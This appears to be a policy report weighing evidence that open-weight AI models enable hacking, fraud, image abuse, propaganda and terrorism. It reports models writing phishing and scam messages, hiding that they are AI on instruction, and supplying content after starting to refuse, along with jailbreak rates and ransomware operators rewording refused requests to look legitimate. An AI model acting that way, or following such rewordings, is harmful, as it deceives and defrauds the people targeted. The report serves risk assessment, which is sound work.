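Epoch AI tested GLM-5.3 on current browsers, which is closer to a real attack. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) studied the "patch gap", the time between a developer publishing a fix in its code and users receiving the update. During that time, an attacker can study the fix to find the flaw in the version people are still using.

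GLM-5.3 compromised all six Firefox versions released between September 17 and October 26. It built a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer without the visitor clicking anything. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing and took 12 to 48 hours. Firefox now releases updates weekly, so a criminal who worked at that speed would have several days to use the exploit before the fix arrived.

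In total, the researchers spent much more than this, with over $100,000 going to Firefox, including the cost of building a realistic test environment, and about the same amount to Chrome, which GLM-5.3 failed to compromise. The attacks on the most recent Firefox versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw. The researchers reported it to Mozilla, Firefox's developer, which fixed it on October 27.

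This experiment is the best evidence that open models could cause attacks that would not otherwise happen. Exploiting the patch gap used to take a lot of time and expertise, or special access to a closed model, so few attackers could do it. The researchers tried to imitate an unsophisticated hacker, but they were experienced enough to design the experiment, and a beginner might not get as far. They make no claim about whether open models help attackers more than defenders overall.

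### Whether hackers need a stripped model

GLM-5.2 refuses most requests that openly state a criminal purpose, but it refused none of the ten exploit-development tasks that CAISI gave it without stating one. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, and GLM-5.3 refused nothing in Irregular's simulations.

Epoch AI's researchers had the same experience on paid services, including Z.ai's own. They described their work as a security exercise but otherwise behaved as a real attacker would, and no provider stopped them. Fasano and colleagues found that simple jailbreaks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time, but the same jailbreaks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

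A hacker may therefore gain little from stripping the safeguards from one of these models. The same code can test a company's defences or break through them, so developers find it hard to train a model that refuses hackers but still helps security staff. Removing safeguards probably matters more for requests with no innocent explanation. CAISI left each model's refusal training in place, so a determined user could get at least as much out of GLM-5.2 as CAISI did.

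### Which models criminals have used

In October 2026 the security firm SOCRadar found seven unprotected servers belonging to ransomware affiliates. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment for unlocking them, and affiliates carry out the break-ins for the gangs that supply the software. SOCRadar's *INC and The Gentlemen Ransomware* (2026) links the servers to affiliates of two such gangs. *INC and The Gentlemen Ransomware Affiliates Expose 8,257 AI Messages* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the servers held stolen login details, 46 versions of the encryption program and conversations with AI models.

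The criminals had targeted about 62 organisations. AI agents carried out the intrusions, while a human operator wrote the instructions for each victim and approved every step. The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026) says the criminals used commercial models through OpenRouter. OpenRouter sells access to both closed models and open-weight models that other companies run, so "commercial models" could mean either kind.

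The evidence does not fit a stripped model running on the criminals' own computers. When a model refused, the operator usually reworded the request to make it look legitimate, which would rarely have been necessary with a stripped model.

These attacks look more like faster versions of existing crimes than a new kind of crime. The main operator already supplied several partners in the ransomware business. The affiliates got in through known flaws and then relied heavily on stolen passwords. In one case, a single reused password opened the victim's servers, backups and security systems. The affiliates' own records show mixed results against the security software that large companies use. AI may still have let them attack more organisations than they could have by hand, but nobody has estimated how many more.

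The clearest case of criminals or spies using an open-weight model is LAMEHUG, a malicious program that Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, reported in July 2025. CERT-UA linked it with moderate confidence to the Russian military hacking group APT28. On a victim's computer, the program used one of Alibaba's Qwen models to generate commands for collecting information and documents. Ordinary malware carries such commands inside it, so the model probably added little. The model also ran on a service reached through Hugging Face, so a host could cut off access.

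Claude appears in more of the published cases. Anthropic has documented criminals using its models for extortion, as well as what it called the first AI-orchestrated espionage campaign. The Hacker News links the ransomware operator's rewording of requests to a campaign by an attacker called CyberXero, who used Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code.

| Case | Model | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Extortion and espionage that Anthropic documented | Claude | Closed |
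| CyberXero | Claude Code | Closed |
| Break-in at Hugging Face, July 2026 | OpenAI's agents, during a test | Closed, with safeguards off |
| LAMEHUG, July 2025 | Qwen | Open-weight, on a hosted service |
| INC and The Gentlemen affiliates | Commercial models on OpenRouter | Closed or open-weight |

This table almost certainly understates the use of open models. Anthropic can see when people misuse Claude and chooses to publish what it finds. No provider can see how a criminal uses a model on their own machine, and investigators learned about the ransomware affiliates only because the affiliates had left their servers exposed. The shortage of cases involving stripped models is therefore weak evidence that criminals avoid them, and somewhat better evidence that criminals don't need them, since many have managed with closed models.

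Saxe, who otherwise defends open release, thinks privacy could change this. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, he argues that criminals could use teams of private agents for every stage of a break-in, much as people have already done with Claude, but without any provider being able to see it.

Ransomware figures from before GLM-5.3 show no sharp overall rise. *Ransomware incidents in Japan in the first half of 2026* (Takeda, 2026) found that incidents in Japan rose by 4.7 percent from a year earlier, although the Qilin gang appeared to be using AI. Another gang, The Gentlemen, grew much faster and accounted for 300 incidents in three months, according to *The Gentlemen Overtakes Qilin as Most Prolific Ransomware Threat* (Palmer, 2026). A gang can grow quickly by attracting affiliates from its rivals, so its growth alone is weak evidence of AI's effect. These figures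 mostly predate even GLM-5.2, so they are more useful as a baseline than as a test of the newest open models.

### The flaws of October 2026

Developers and researchers disclosed so many severe software flaws in October 2026 that people began calling it "Black October". The flaws included PHP2Shell and another in GitLab, a service companies use to store and manage code. Late in the month, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals amid suspicions that hackers had stolen billions of dollars.

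The security firm VulnCheck counted more than 100,000 security flaws recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026). VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4 percent.

That steady percentage implies that the number of exploited flaws roughly doubled, from fewer than 700 in 2025 to about 1,400 in 2026. The 2026 figure is a rough estimate because attackers may still exploit flaws found late in the year. The count also doesn't measure damage, since one flaw can affect a handful of victims or many thousands.

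Much of the rise comes from people trying to repair software. Microsoft fixed over 1,400 flaws in October and credits language models for the volume, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (October 2026). The total includes flaws that developers find and repair as well as flaws that criminals find.

Only a small part of the total has a known connection to open models. If every flaw that Z.ai reported had entered the public record in 2026, GLM-5.3 would account for about 2.4 percent of the 100,000. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gave trusted defenders early access to Mythos Preview, found more than 10,000 flaws. On the same assumption, that would be about 10 percent. Other people have surely used open models to find flaws without mentioning it, but nobody can calculate open models' full share because public records need not name the model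 used.

Closed and open models may also together lead to attacks that neither would cause alone. For example, defenders could use a closed model to find a flaw and then publish the repair, and an attacker could use an open model to work backwards from the repair to an exploit. Ament and colleagues recommend that defenders keep repairs private until they are ready to send them to users, which could shorten the patch gap.

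In October, AI seems to have greatly increased the number of flaws that people found, and open models could have helped attackers exploit some of them. There is no good evidence that open models caused the wave of disclosures. The public evidence does not connect the attackers in the Binance thefts, or in most other break-ins, to any particular model.

### From a flaw to damage

A flaw has to go through several steps before it hurts anyone. Models often begin by making a program crash, and most crashes are useless to an attacker or have a known cause. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), the research behind CyberGym, a common test of how well models find flaws, produced 759 crashes, from which human checkers confirmed nine previously unknown flaws, or about one for every 84 crashes.

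The attacker must then turn the flaw into a reliable exploit, and many flaws can only cause a crash. Modern browsers also have several layers of protection. GLM-5.3 had to combine several weaknesses to read files through Firefox, and it never managed to read files through Chrome.

An attacker with a working exploit still has to find a victim. If the exploit is delivered through a malicious web page, the attacker must get people to visit it before their browsers update. An attack on a company's server works only if the company runs the flawed version of the software. Once inside, the attacker has to find valuable data, obtain wider access and avoid the security staff. A ransomware gang must then persuade the victim to pay, and afterwards launder the money.

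Suppose an attack has five steps, each with a 50 percent chance of success, so the whole attack succeeds about 3 percent of the time. A model that guaranteed success at one step would raise this only to 6 percent. A model that raised every step to 70 percent would raise it to 17 percent, more than five times the original rate. These numbers are invented, and in practice a failure at one step may affect the others. But the example helps explain why Saxe worries more about agents that assist throughout an attack than about a model that is brilliant at finding flaws.

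Attackers can also skip steps. The ransomware affiliates used known flaws and passwords that people had reused, so they did not need to discover new flaws. A model that helps criminals find and sort victims could therefore do a lot of damage without scoring well on exploit tests.

Some of the difficult steps were already possible without these models. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) points out that researchers can already find, without such models, many of the flaws that Mythos finds. This reduces the uplift for skilled attackers, but not for unskilled ones.

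### Lambert's forecast

In early October, Lambert took the absence of visible disaster as evidence that people had exaggerated the danger. He wrote that GLM-5.3 had roughly reached the ability that made Mythos alarming, and that little seemed to have changed in the month or more since GLM-5.3's weights came out. He also predicted that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos in April. He expected more security incidents, but because existing trends would speed up, not because of a sudden jump.

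After the Black October disclosures, Lambert revisited the forecast in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, published on October 30 (Lambert, 2026). He says he largely stands by it but is "nervous about it". He concedes that he should have explained what he meant by "fine" and given more credit to people in AI safety who had predicted a period of instability without calling it a catastrophe. He now expects an expensive and difficult change in how the whole industry maintains software.

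Lambert does not accept the more dramatic warnings, such as podcast host Rob Wiblin's statement in April that Mythos in the hands of criminals or hostile states "would be an actual disaster". He finds blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's prediction of "chaos" more reasonable, though he thinks the chaos has so far affected mainly companies that run large digital services. He sees evidence that technology companies are having to work much harder, but not that public infrastructure is going down.

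His forecast described October reasonably well. The known criminal cases look like acceleration, and the share of flaws that attackers exploit did not jump. But the forecast was hard to refute, because he allowed for "a clear increase" in incidents without saying how large an increase would count against it. Brockman also predicted an acceleration in his August warning, so the events of those few weeks could support both predictions.

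The claim about publishing Mythos in April is weaker, because the months after GLM-5.3's release cannot show what an April release would have done. Anyone who had downloaded Mythos in April could have attacked software that defenders had not yet searched with it. By the time GLM-5.3's weights came out, defenders had a head start of more than four months. How much they used it is uncertain, because finding flaws is easier than repairing them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026) cites a VulnCheck review that counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to developers.

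One quiet month was also a short test, because criminals need time to learn a new tool and some victims discover a break-in long after it happens. Lambert's nervousness on October 30 seems to fit the evidence better than his confidence a few weeks earlier.

### Data that would settle the dispute

Investigators could start by recording which model attackers used in each serious incident, where it ran, and what the attackers could do before they used it. If ten experienced gangs switched from Claude to GLM-5.3, that would be evidence that existing attackers were replacing closed models with open ones. Ten successful attacks by unskilled newcomers using open models would be evidence that those models had created new attackers.

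Lawfare has suggested that governments collect figures on how many previously unknown flaws each model release uncovers, how severe they are, whether developers repair them, and how well older and open-weight models find them. The last figure would be especially useful, because if models that have been public for a year can find most of the same flaws, withholding the newest models achieves less.

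The time between a published fix and the first attack on the flaw would also help show whether open models are contributing to attacks. If patch-gap attacks rose for software that open models can compromise, without a similar rise for software that only closed models can compromise, the difference would be hard to explain unless open models were responsible. Firefox and Chrome offer a rough comparison, since GLM-5.3 could compromise one but not the other.

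Researchers could measure uplift directly by giving beginners and experienced testers the same simulated network and randomly assigning them to use an open model, a version stripped of its safeguards, a closed model with its safeguards on, or ordinary tools only. If beginners did much better with an open model than with the closed one, that would support restricting open models. If they did just as well with the closed model, the case for restricting open ones would be much weaker, at least for hacking. AISI and CAISI have so far mostly measured what models can do by themselves, which leaves out the person who chooses the victim and decides what to do with the access.

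## Fraud, sexual abuse and propaganda

Fraud, sexual abuse and propaganda take much less technical skill than breaking into a company's network, so a small open model running on a laptop may be enough. But offenders also have other means. Closed chatbots write fluent emails, scam gangs have thousands of workers, and governments were spreading false stories long before language models existed. People therefore disagree about how much of this harm would disappear if nobody could download a model.

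A strong link between open models and a harm requires evidence that offenders use these models and would do less harm if they had only closed models and older methods. The evidence on fake sexual images comes closest to showing both. Most of the evidence on fraud concerns closed models. At least one propaganda network appears to run a model stripped of its safeguards, but nobody has shown that the network gained many readers by using it.

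### Phishing

AI can already write phishing emails that work about as well as an expert's. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) tested spear phishing, in which the attacker tailors each message to its target, on 101 people divided into four groups. In the control group, 12 percent clicked the link. The rate was 54 percent for emails by human experts, 54 percent for emails from an AI system working without human help, and 56 percent when a person assisted the system. With only about 25 people per group, the experiment could have missed a fairly large difference between the experts and the AI. The system ran on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both closed models, according to the researchers' summary, *Human study on AI spear phishing campaigns*.

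Larger trials had similar results. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) compared AI-written and human-written emails sent to roughly 9,000 employees of a large public university. The AI's emails were as effective as those by communications professionals, according to *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (2026). *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) used little more than the email addresses of 7,700 people to collect personal information about them. According to Phishing Tackle, a company that trains staff to spot such emails, personalised messages got nearly three times as many clicks as generic ones and cost about three US cents each. At that price, writing to all 7,700 people would cost about $230, which is the most a fraudster could save by using a free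 open model.

Personal details make a fake email more convincing only when they fit the recipient. In *Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o wrote emails to 180 working Americans using four levels of detail, from the name of the workplace up to a colleague's name and a shared project. The participants knew the emails were fake. Each extra level of detail raised their rating of how convincing an email was by 2.4 points out of 100, and the odds of their saying they would click by 28 percent. Wrong or vague details made them suspicious. People may misjudge what they would do, so the clicks that Czybik and colleagues recorded are a better guide to the size of the effect.

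A fraudster may not need a leading model if accurate details are much of what makes a phishing email convincing. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh, 2026) compared three closed models with two open ones, Google's Gemma 7B and Meta's Llama 3.3. The models used public Instagram posts by 200 people to write 17,916 emails, which the researchers did not send. Other language models judged the emails, and two people checked a sample of 150. The table shows the share of these emails, and of real spear-phishing emails from an industry database, that met three of the study's eight standards.

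| Source of the emails | Persuasive | Personalised | Credible sender |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (closed) | 99.7% | 92% | 88% |
| Claude 3 Haiku (closed) | 99% | 87% | 78% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (closed) | 98% | 90% | 80% |
| Gemma 7B (open) | 96% | 85% | 59% |
| Llama 3.3 (open) | 78% | 75% | 57% |
| Real spear phishing | 33% | 9% | 15% |

The open models were worse at inventing a believable sender, and Llama often signed its emails with a generic pseudonym, but both models easily beat the real phishing emails. In a separate test, 70 people rated how suspicious emails looked on a scale from 1 to 5. The AI-written phishing averaged 2.75 and the real phishing 4.44. People who saw the AI-written emails found them less suspicious than harmless ones, which averaged 3.11. The harmless emails came from the archive of Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001, so they may have looked odd to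 a reader in the 2020s. The raters were also not the emails' intended targets.

Both open models date from 2024, so restricting future releases would do little to stop phishing of this quality.

*Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) tested emails written by open and closed models on 108 older volunteers in California. Twelve of them clicked on a link. The study focused on older people because Americans aged 60 and over reported losing almost $4.9 billion to online fraud in 2024.

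| Model or chatbot | Type | Emails sent | Successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta AI, built on Llama | Open-weight | 91 | 8 |
| DeepSeek | Open-weight | 40 | 0 |
| Grok | Closed | 83 | 3 |
| GPT | Closed | 33 | 0 |
| Claude | Closed | 22 | 1 |

The open models succeeded with 6 percent of their emails and the closed ones with 3 percent. Chance could easily explain the difference, and the emails followed different templates. The volunteers may also have been unusually careful because they knew the study was about email.

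The same researchers tested how readily six models with their safeguards in place would write such messages. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 resisted best. The other four each complied with at least one type of simple request or jailbreak in 70 percent or more of attempts. Of those four, DeepSeek's model and Llama 4 were open, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 were closed. Meta AI, also with its safeguards in place, wrote one of the emails in the trial even though the request openly said that the aim was to cheat people out of money.

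Phishing currently depends little on open models, because a fraudster can do the same work with several closed ones. It would depend on them more if closed providers got much better at refusing and banning fraudsters, since open models would then be the obvious substitute. A good test would randomly assign targets to receive emails written by a closed model with its safeguards on, an unmodified open model or one stripped of its safeguards. It would also record how often the closed model refused and how quickly its provider closed the account.

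### Romance scams

Some gangs start a fake relationship with a stranger by text, build trust over weeks or months, and then persuade the victim to put money into a fraudulent cryptocurrency platform. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 people who had worked in such operations. Most were low-level scammers whom traffickers had forced into compounds in Southeast Asia. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87 percent of the staff found victims and chatted with them, and senior staff took over to extract the money.

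From late 2024, the team asked 34 insiders about AI, and all said their operations used ChatGPT every day. Workers pasted in their conversations and had it translate messages, improve the tone or draft replies. Managers forbade models from Chinese companies because they feared surveillance by the Chinese government. That fear makes sense for a Chinese company's app, but the gangs could have run a model on their own computers without sending the conversations to anyone, instead of using a closed service like ChatGPT.

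The researchers then tested whether AI could handle the relationship by itself. Twenty-two volunteers texted two partners for a week, believing both were human. One was a person, and the other was an AI agent that used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The agent made small typing mistakes, waited before answering and went offline at night. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46 percent of the volunteers (about ten people), and the human partners persuaded 18 percent (about four).

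This is good evidence that AI can win a stranger's trust, but weaker evidence that it does so better than a professional. The human partners had six hours of training, while real scammers practise for months and may face violence if they miss their targets. The AI and human partners also recommended different apps. Ten other participants dropped out before the end.

Safeguards did little to prevent any of this. A single instruction made the closed models hide that they were AI. Three widely used content filters, including one from OpenAI, flagged none of the scam conversations, probably because a friendly chat looks harmless until someone asks for money. A stripped model would therefore help a scammer little more than a closed model during the weeks of chatting.

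Open models could make more difference by lowering costs. Insiders said that gangs had not fully automated their scams because trafficked workers were still cheaper than paying a provider for each message. A gang that ran an open model on its own hardware could avoid those fees, and some gangs already employ AI specialists. But hardware and technicians also cost money, and the saving will shrink as providers cut their prices.

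So far, the evidence links romance scams to ChatGPT and forced labour much more than to open models. That could change if police who raid scam compounds record which models they find and how many of the messages people still write. Open models would have made a clear difference if a gang had replaced most of its workers with one running on its own servers and could not have afforded a closed model.

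### Losses that victims report

In 2025, the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center counted AI-related fraud separately for the first time. It received 22,364 such complaints, with losses of $893 million, according to SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026). Those losses were about 4 percent of the $20.877 billion lost to all online crime, across more than a million complaints.

People who reported AI-related fraud lost about $40,000 on average, roughly twice the average for all complaints, though AI may not be the reason. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that $632 million of the AI-related losses came from investment scams, which cause large losses even without AI. Investment scams cost victims $8.6 billion in total in 2025, compared with $929 million for romance scams, according to the complaint center's brochure (IC3). A scam that uses a fake relationship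 to sell a fake investment could be counted in either category.

The FBI says the AI figures may be too low. Many victims cannot tell that AI wrote the messages, and hardly any could tell whether the model was open. The figures also don't measure how much AI added to losses, since scammers might have taken as much without it. A second year of data will show whether reported AI fraud is growing, but only evidence from the offenders' computers and accounts can show which models they used.

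### Fake sexual images

The evidence against open models is strongest for images, which usually come from a different kind of model that turns a written description or an existing photo into a new picture. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that modified open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. It cites, among other sources, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds abuse material online and works to get it removed. The paper's 22 authors include staff of Hugging Face and the British AI Security Institute, so this view is not limited to people who want to restrict open models.

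The finding describes which tools offenders use, but not how many images they would have made without them. They would probably have made far fewer. A company that runs a closed image model can check the request and the finished picture, and report the customer. Someone running an open model at home avoids all of this. Kapoor and colleagues had already judged the marginal risk of fake sexual images of real people considerable in 2024. Before these models, people made fake images with editing software, but each one took time and skill.

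AI-generated images of child sexual abuse can do serious harm even though they are not recordings of real abuse. Offenders can use them to humiliate or blackmail the person they appear to show. Police may also spend time searching for a child who does not exist, which delays help for real children.

The link to open models is therefore strong for this harm, although most of the research Casper and colleagues cite dates from 2024 and 2025, and offenders may have changed their tools since. The Internet Watch Foundation and its American counterpart, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, could publish how often investigators can identify the model behind an image, and how often that model is open. Investigators could do the same for nudification services, which turn an ordinary photo into a fake nude. Customers of these services may not know which model they are using.

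Image models are a useful precedent for language models because people modified public ones for abuse and shared the modified versions, which the developers could not recall. However, open language models may not cause as much sexual harm. Retraining an image model can give it a new ability, such as depicting a particular child, whereas removing a language model's safeguards only stops it from refusing. Text also cannot show a recognisable person's body, although people can use it to harass, blackmail or groom someone.

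### Companion chatbots

Sexual role-play is one of the main uses of language models stripped of safeguards. It need not hurt anyone when adults are writing fiction. The greater worries are role-play about children or real people, and services that let in minors or people in distress without the protections a careful provider would add.

Some of the harm people associate with companion chatbots does not depend on open models. In the experiment by Gressel and colleagues, volunteers sent most of their messages to an AI partner that ran on closed models and stuck to friendly conversation, and one described its company as "almost addictive". Casper and colleagues note that a flattering update to GPT-4o, also a closed model, encouraged self-harm. OpenAI withdrew that update in 2025, but a companion website with its own copy of an open model can keep a harmful version running for as long as customers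 pay.

Open models therefore probably contribute a good deal to explicit role-play that closed providers forbid, and much less to emotional dependence. How much harm either causes is still unclear. Researchers could follow users of uncensored and mainstream companion sites for several months and compare how many in each group develop new problems. For grooming and blackmail, police would need to record whether the offender used a chatbot and, if so, which model it ran on.

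### CopyCop

CopyCop, also known as Storm-1516, is a Russian network of fake news websites and probably the best-documented case of a hostile group running a language model stripped of safeguards on its own servers. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) attributes the sites to John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, with support from Russian military intelligence. Recorded Future, which sells intelligence about such threats, counted at least 300 new sites between January and September 2025. Most posed as local news outlets in France, Germany or the United States.

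The evidence that Dougan runs his own model is fairly good. At a public event in Moscow, he mentioned an "uncensored" version of Llama, and a French television interview showed code on his screen for running models locally. The Washington Post and the US Treasury have linked his servers to money from Russian military intelligence. It is less certain which model he uses. Recorded Future names two stripped 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3, largely because they are popular and because one article included a knowledge cutoff date that roughly matches.

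Dougan wanted his own model partly because he thought Western ones were biased against Russia's view of events. He said he had asked the Russian state news agency TASS for articles to train it on. Running a model privately also meant no provider could close his account.

The quality of the articles suffered. Some included comments from the model's output about the writing task, such as a note about aiming for a clear and concise summary. Others included complaints that the instructions were confusing. Recorded Future suggests that removing the safeguards may have made the model worse at following instructions, but an unmodified model of that size might have made similar mistakes.

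CopyCop uses the model mainly to rewrite real news stories, which make its fake newspapers look active. Its operators later add false stories meant to do damage. Of 35 sites aimed at Americans, only six had carried CopyCop's original stories or been mentioned on social media. The rest had published only rewritten news. The false stories rely on forged documents, deepfake videos and interviews with invented whistleblowers. Recorded Future (2024) judged that people had probably written the targeted articles it saw.

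By early June 2024, CopyCop's new AI-written filler articles had received little or no attention on social media. But its targeted stories in 2025 regularly drew a lot of engagement, with help from pro-Russian influencers. The network's audience therefore seems to come mostly from its invented scandals and the people who spread them.

Counts of websites and articles can make propaganda look more effective than it is. NewsGuard's *Hijacking Trusted Media Brands* reports that cases of Russian imitation of trusted news brands rose by 850 percent in a year. This figure does not show how many people believed the imitations or whether AI made them.

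Padding that few people read could still reach the public through chatbots that search the web. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on subjects that mainstream news outlets barely cover. Claude repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in 70 percent of 128 answers, and Mistral Large did so in 71 percent. Both models took the claims from pages they found online, so Claude, a closed model, had no real advantage. The test covered Kremlin-aligned sites in general and does not show that CopyCop's padding influenced any of the answers.

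CopyCop's use of an open model is well supported, but the model probably gave the network a modest advantage. It let the network publish more and may have helped the network expand into Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili. A network backed by a military intelligence agency could have paid people to rewrite news stories instead. A small group without such backing would gain more from the model. Platforms could measure this advantage by comparing the reach of AI-written and human-written articles from the same network, and checking whether the network's output falls when it loses access to a closed model.

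### How persuasive a small open model can be

CopyCop publishes articles for anyone to read, but people can also use a model to persuade one person at a time. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*, reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Each participant discussed a political issue with one of 19 models, open and closed, and the model argued for a particular position. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference in final ratings between these participants and a control group.

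Larger models were more persuasive than smaller ones given the same further training. Across all the models, a tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added about 1.6 points to its persuasive effect. But adding a second model, called a reward model, raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, which can run on a laptop, from about 6 points to about 9, at least as high as that of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The reward model was trained to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, Llama generated at least 12 possible replies, and the reward model selected the one it rated most persuasive.

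In the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), Hackenburg says that people can fine-tune very small models to be "as persuasive as massive, proprietary AI systems". The process was harder than that suggests, because retraining Llama itself on successful conversations did not make it significantly more persuasive. The gain came from the reward model, a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained through OpenAI's service on 56,283 conversations.

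A propagandist who copied this method exactly would therefore depend on the provider of a closed model, which might notice and shut down the account. A newer open model could probably replace GPT-4o, but the experiments did not test this. The propagandist would also have to collect tens of thousands of conversations in which real people reported how their views had changed.

The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Each additional factual claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. The most persuasive models and instructions also tended to produce more false claims, but the falsehoods do not seem to have helped. When the researchers told a larger Llama model to make up information, its accuracy fell and it became no more persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the participant added less than one point, whereas personal details nearly tripled the clicks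 on phishing emails. Personal details matter more in fraud because the message has to look as if it comes from someone the victim would trust, while the same political argument can work on almost anyone.

Human labour may be a poor substitute for open models in this kind of persuasion, since *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that AI did better than skilled people. Closed models are a much better substitute, because GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 all argued for the positions that Hackenburg and colleagues gave them, and a campaign could use them until a provider stopped it. So although there is strong evidence that small open models can persuade, the evidence that persuasion depends on them is weak. Researchers could test whether it does by repeating the experiment with only open models, including the reward model, and then checking whether providers of closed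 models detect and stop a similar campaign on their own services.

### Elections and public trust

None of these experiments measured votes. A companion study in the journal Nature came closer by asking more than 2,000 people about the 2024 US presidential candidates. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that about six minutes with a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, though a person could move that far and still vote for Trump.

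The effect also depends on how many voters talk with the model. Suppose a campaign got 1 percent of voters to talk with a model as persuasive as the improved Llama, and each moved by 9 points. The average across all voters would move by 0.09 points. Hackenburg and colleagues found that between 36 and 42 percent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. If the same were true here, the average shift would fall to less than 0.04 points after a month. The 1 percent figure is an assumption and could be too high. The researchers paid their participants, and they warn that few people may choose to have long political arguments with a chatbot.

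Written messages reach people more easily than conversations do but persuade them less. In the same experiments, a conversation was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. Those messages argued about policy, however, while CopyCop accuses individual politicians of corruption or sexual abuse. A false scandal might change votes even if no argument about taxes or immigration would. Recorded Future says CopyCop's stories have sometimes entered mainstream political debate. People therefore noticed them, but this doesn't show that the stories changed any votes, and some people share a story to mock it.

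To find out whether false stories affected an election, researchers would need to know who saw them. A social media company could share this information in a form that protects users' privacy. The researchers could then survey people who saw a story and similar people who did not, and later check public records of who voted. To attribute any effect to an open model, they would also have to determine what the model contributed, since people might have written the story and influencers might have spread it.

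Researchers need to measure public trust separately because it could fall even if nobody believes the fakes. CopyCop has imitated the BBC and the French public broadcaster France Télévisions, and people who hear about such imitations may start to doubt the real organisations. Warnings about fake news sites could have the same effect. In a survey experiment, researchers could show some people a fake story, others a warning about fakes and others neither, and then ask everyone how much they trust real news outlets.

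## Terrorism and biological weapons

A fraudster needs a steady supply of victims, but a terrorist can kill dozens of people in one attack, and might kill millions by releasing a contagious disease. People disagree about whether open models meaningfully help violent people carry out attacks, and whether that help could lead to deaths on such a scale.

Violent people use AI. When the tool they used is publicly known, it was usually a popular company-hosted chatbot. Models stripped of safeguards will answer almost any question about an attack, but no public case shows that an attack depended on one. Biological attacks are so rare that the evidence about them comes mostly from tests of models and the history of failed weapons programmes.

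### A test of 27 models

In July 2026 Tech Against Terrorism, the non-profit that Hadley founded, published a pilot study of how AI models respond to requests for help with terrorism. According to its *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026), the group put almost 2,500 questions to 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. About a third of the answers gave a would-be attacker usable help beyond what a web search easily finds. The models refused outright 57 percent of the time, and in another 15 percent of answers began by refusing but then supplied the content.

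Two of the 27 models had been stripped of safeguards, and they complied with 89 and 100 percent of requests. DW's *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026) puts the share of usable answers across all the models at 32 percent. The share for the other 25 was about 27 percent, if every model got the same number of questions and the stripped models gave a usable answer each time they complied.

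To judge uplift, Tech Against Terrorism had an AI agent run the web searches that a competent person might try in a similar amount of time. It then graded how much further the model's answer went. For chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, the grade also had to reflect accuracy, because a confident but wrong answer would not help an attacker. Fifteen models gave at least one answer on these weapons that went beyond public information, and nine of them gave accurate, detailed instructions.

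Requiring only one such answer sets a low standard for a model that answered about 90 questions. The comparison also covers only what a person could read, not whether they could carry it out. A beginner might be unable to follow an accurate answer, or with patience might have found the same material in a specialist book. The 89 and 100 percent figures measure the stripped models' willingness to answer, not the quality of their answers.

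In other ways the pilot probably understates the problem. The questions were all in English and covered 26 of about 150 kinds of misuse. Each model got one chance to answer, with no jailbreak or follow-up, whereas a real user would try again after a refusal. Claiming to be a researcher instead of admitting a harmful purpose raised compliance from 17 to 42 percent, even though the technical content of the request was the same. A terrorist willing to lie may therefore get substantial help from a model with its safeguards intact.

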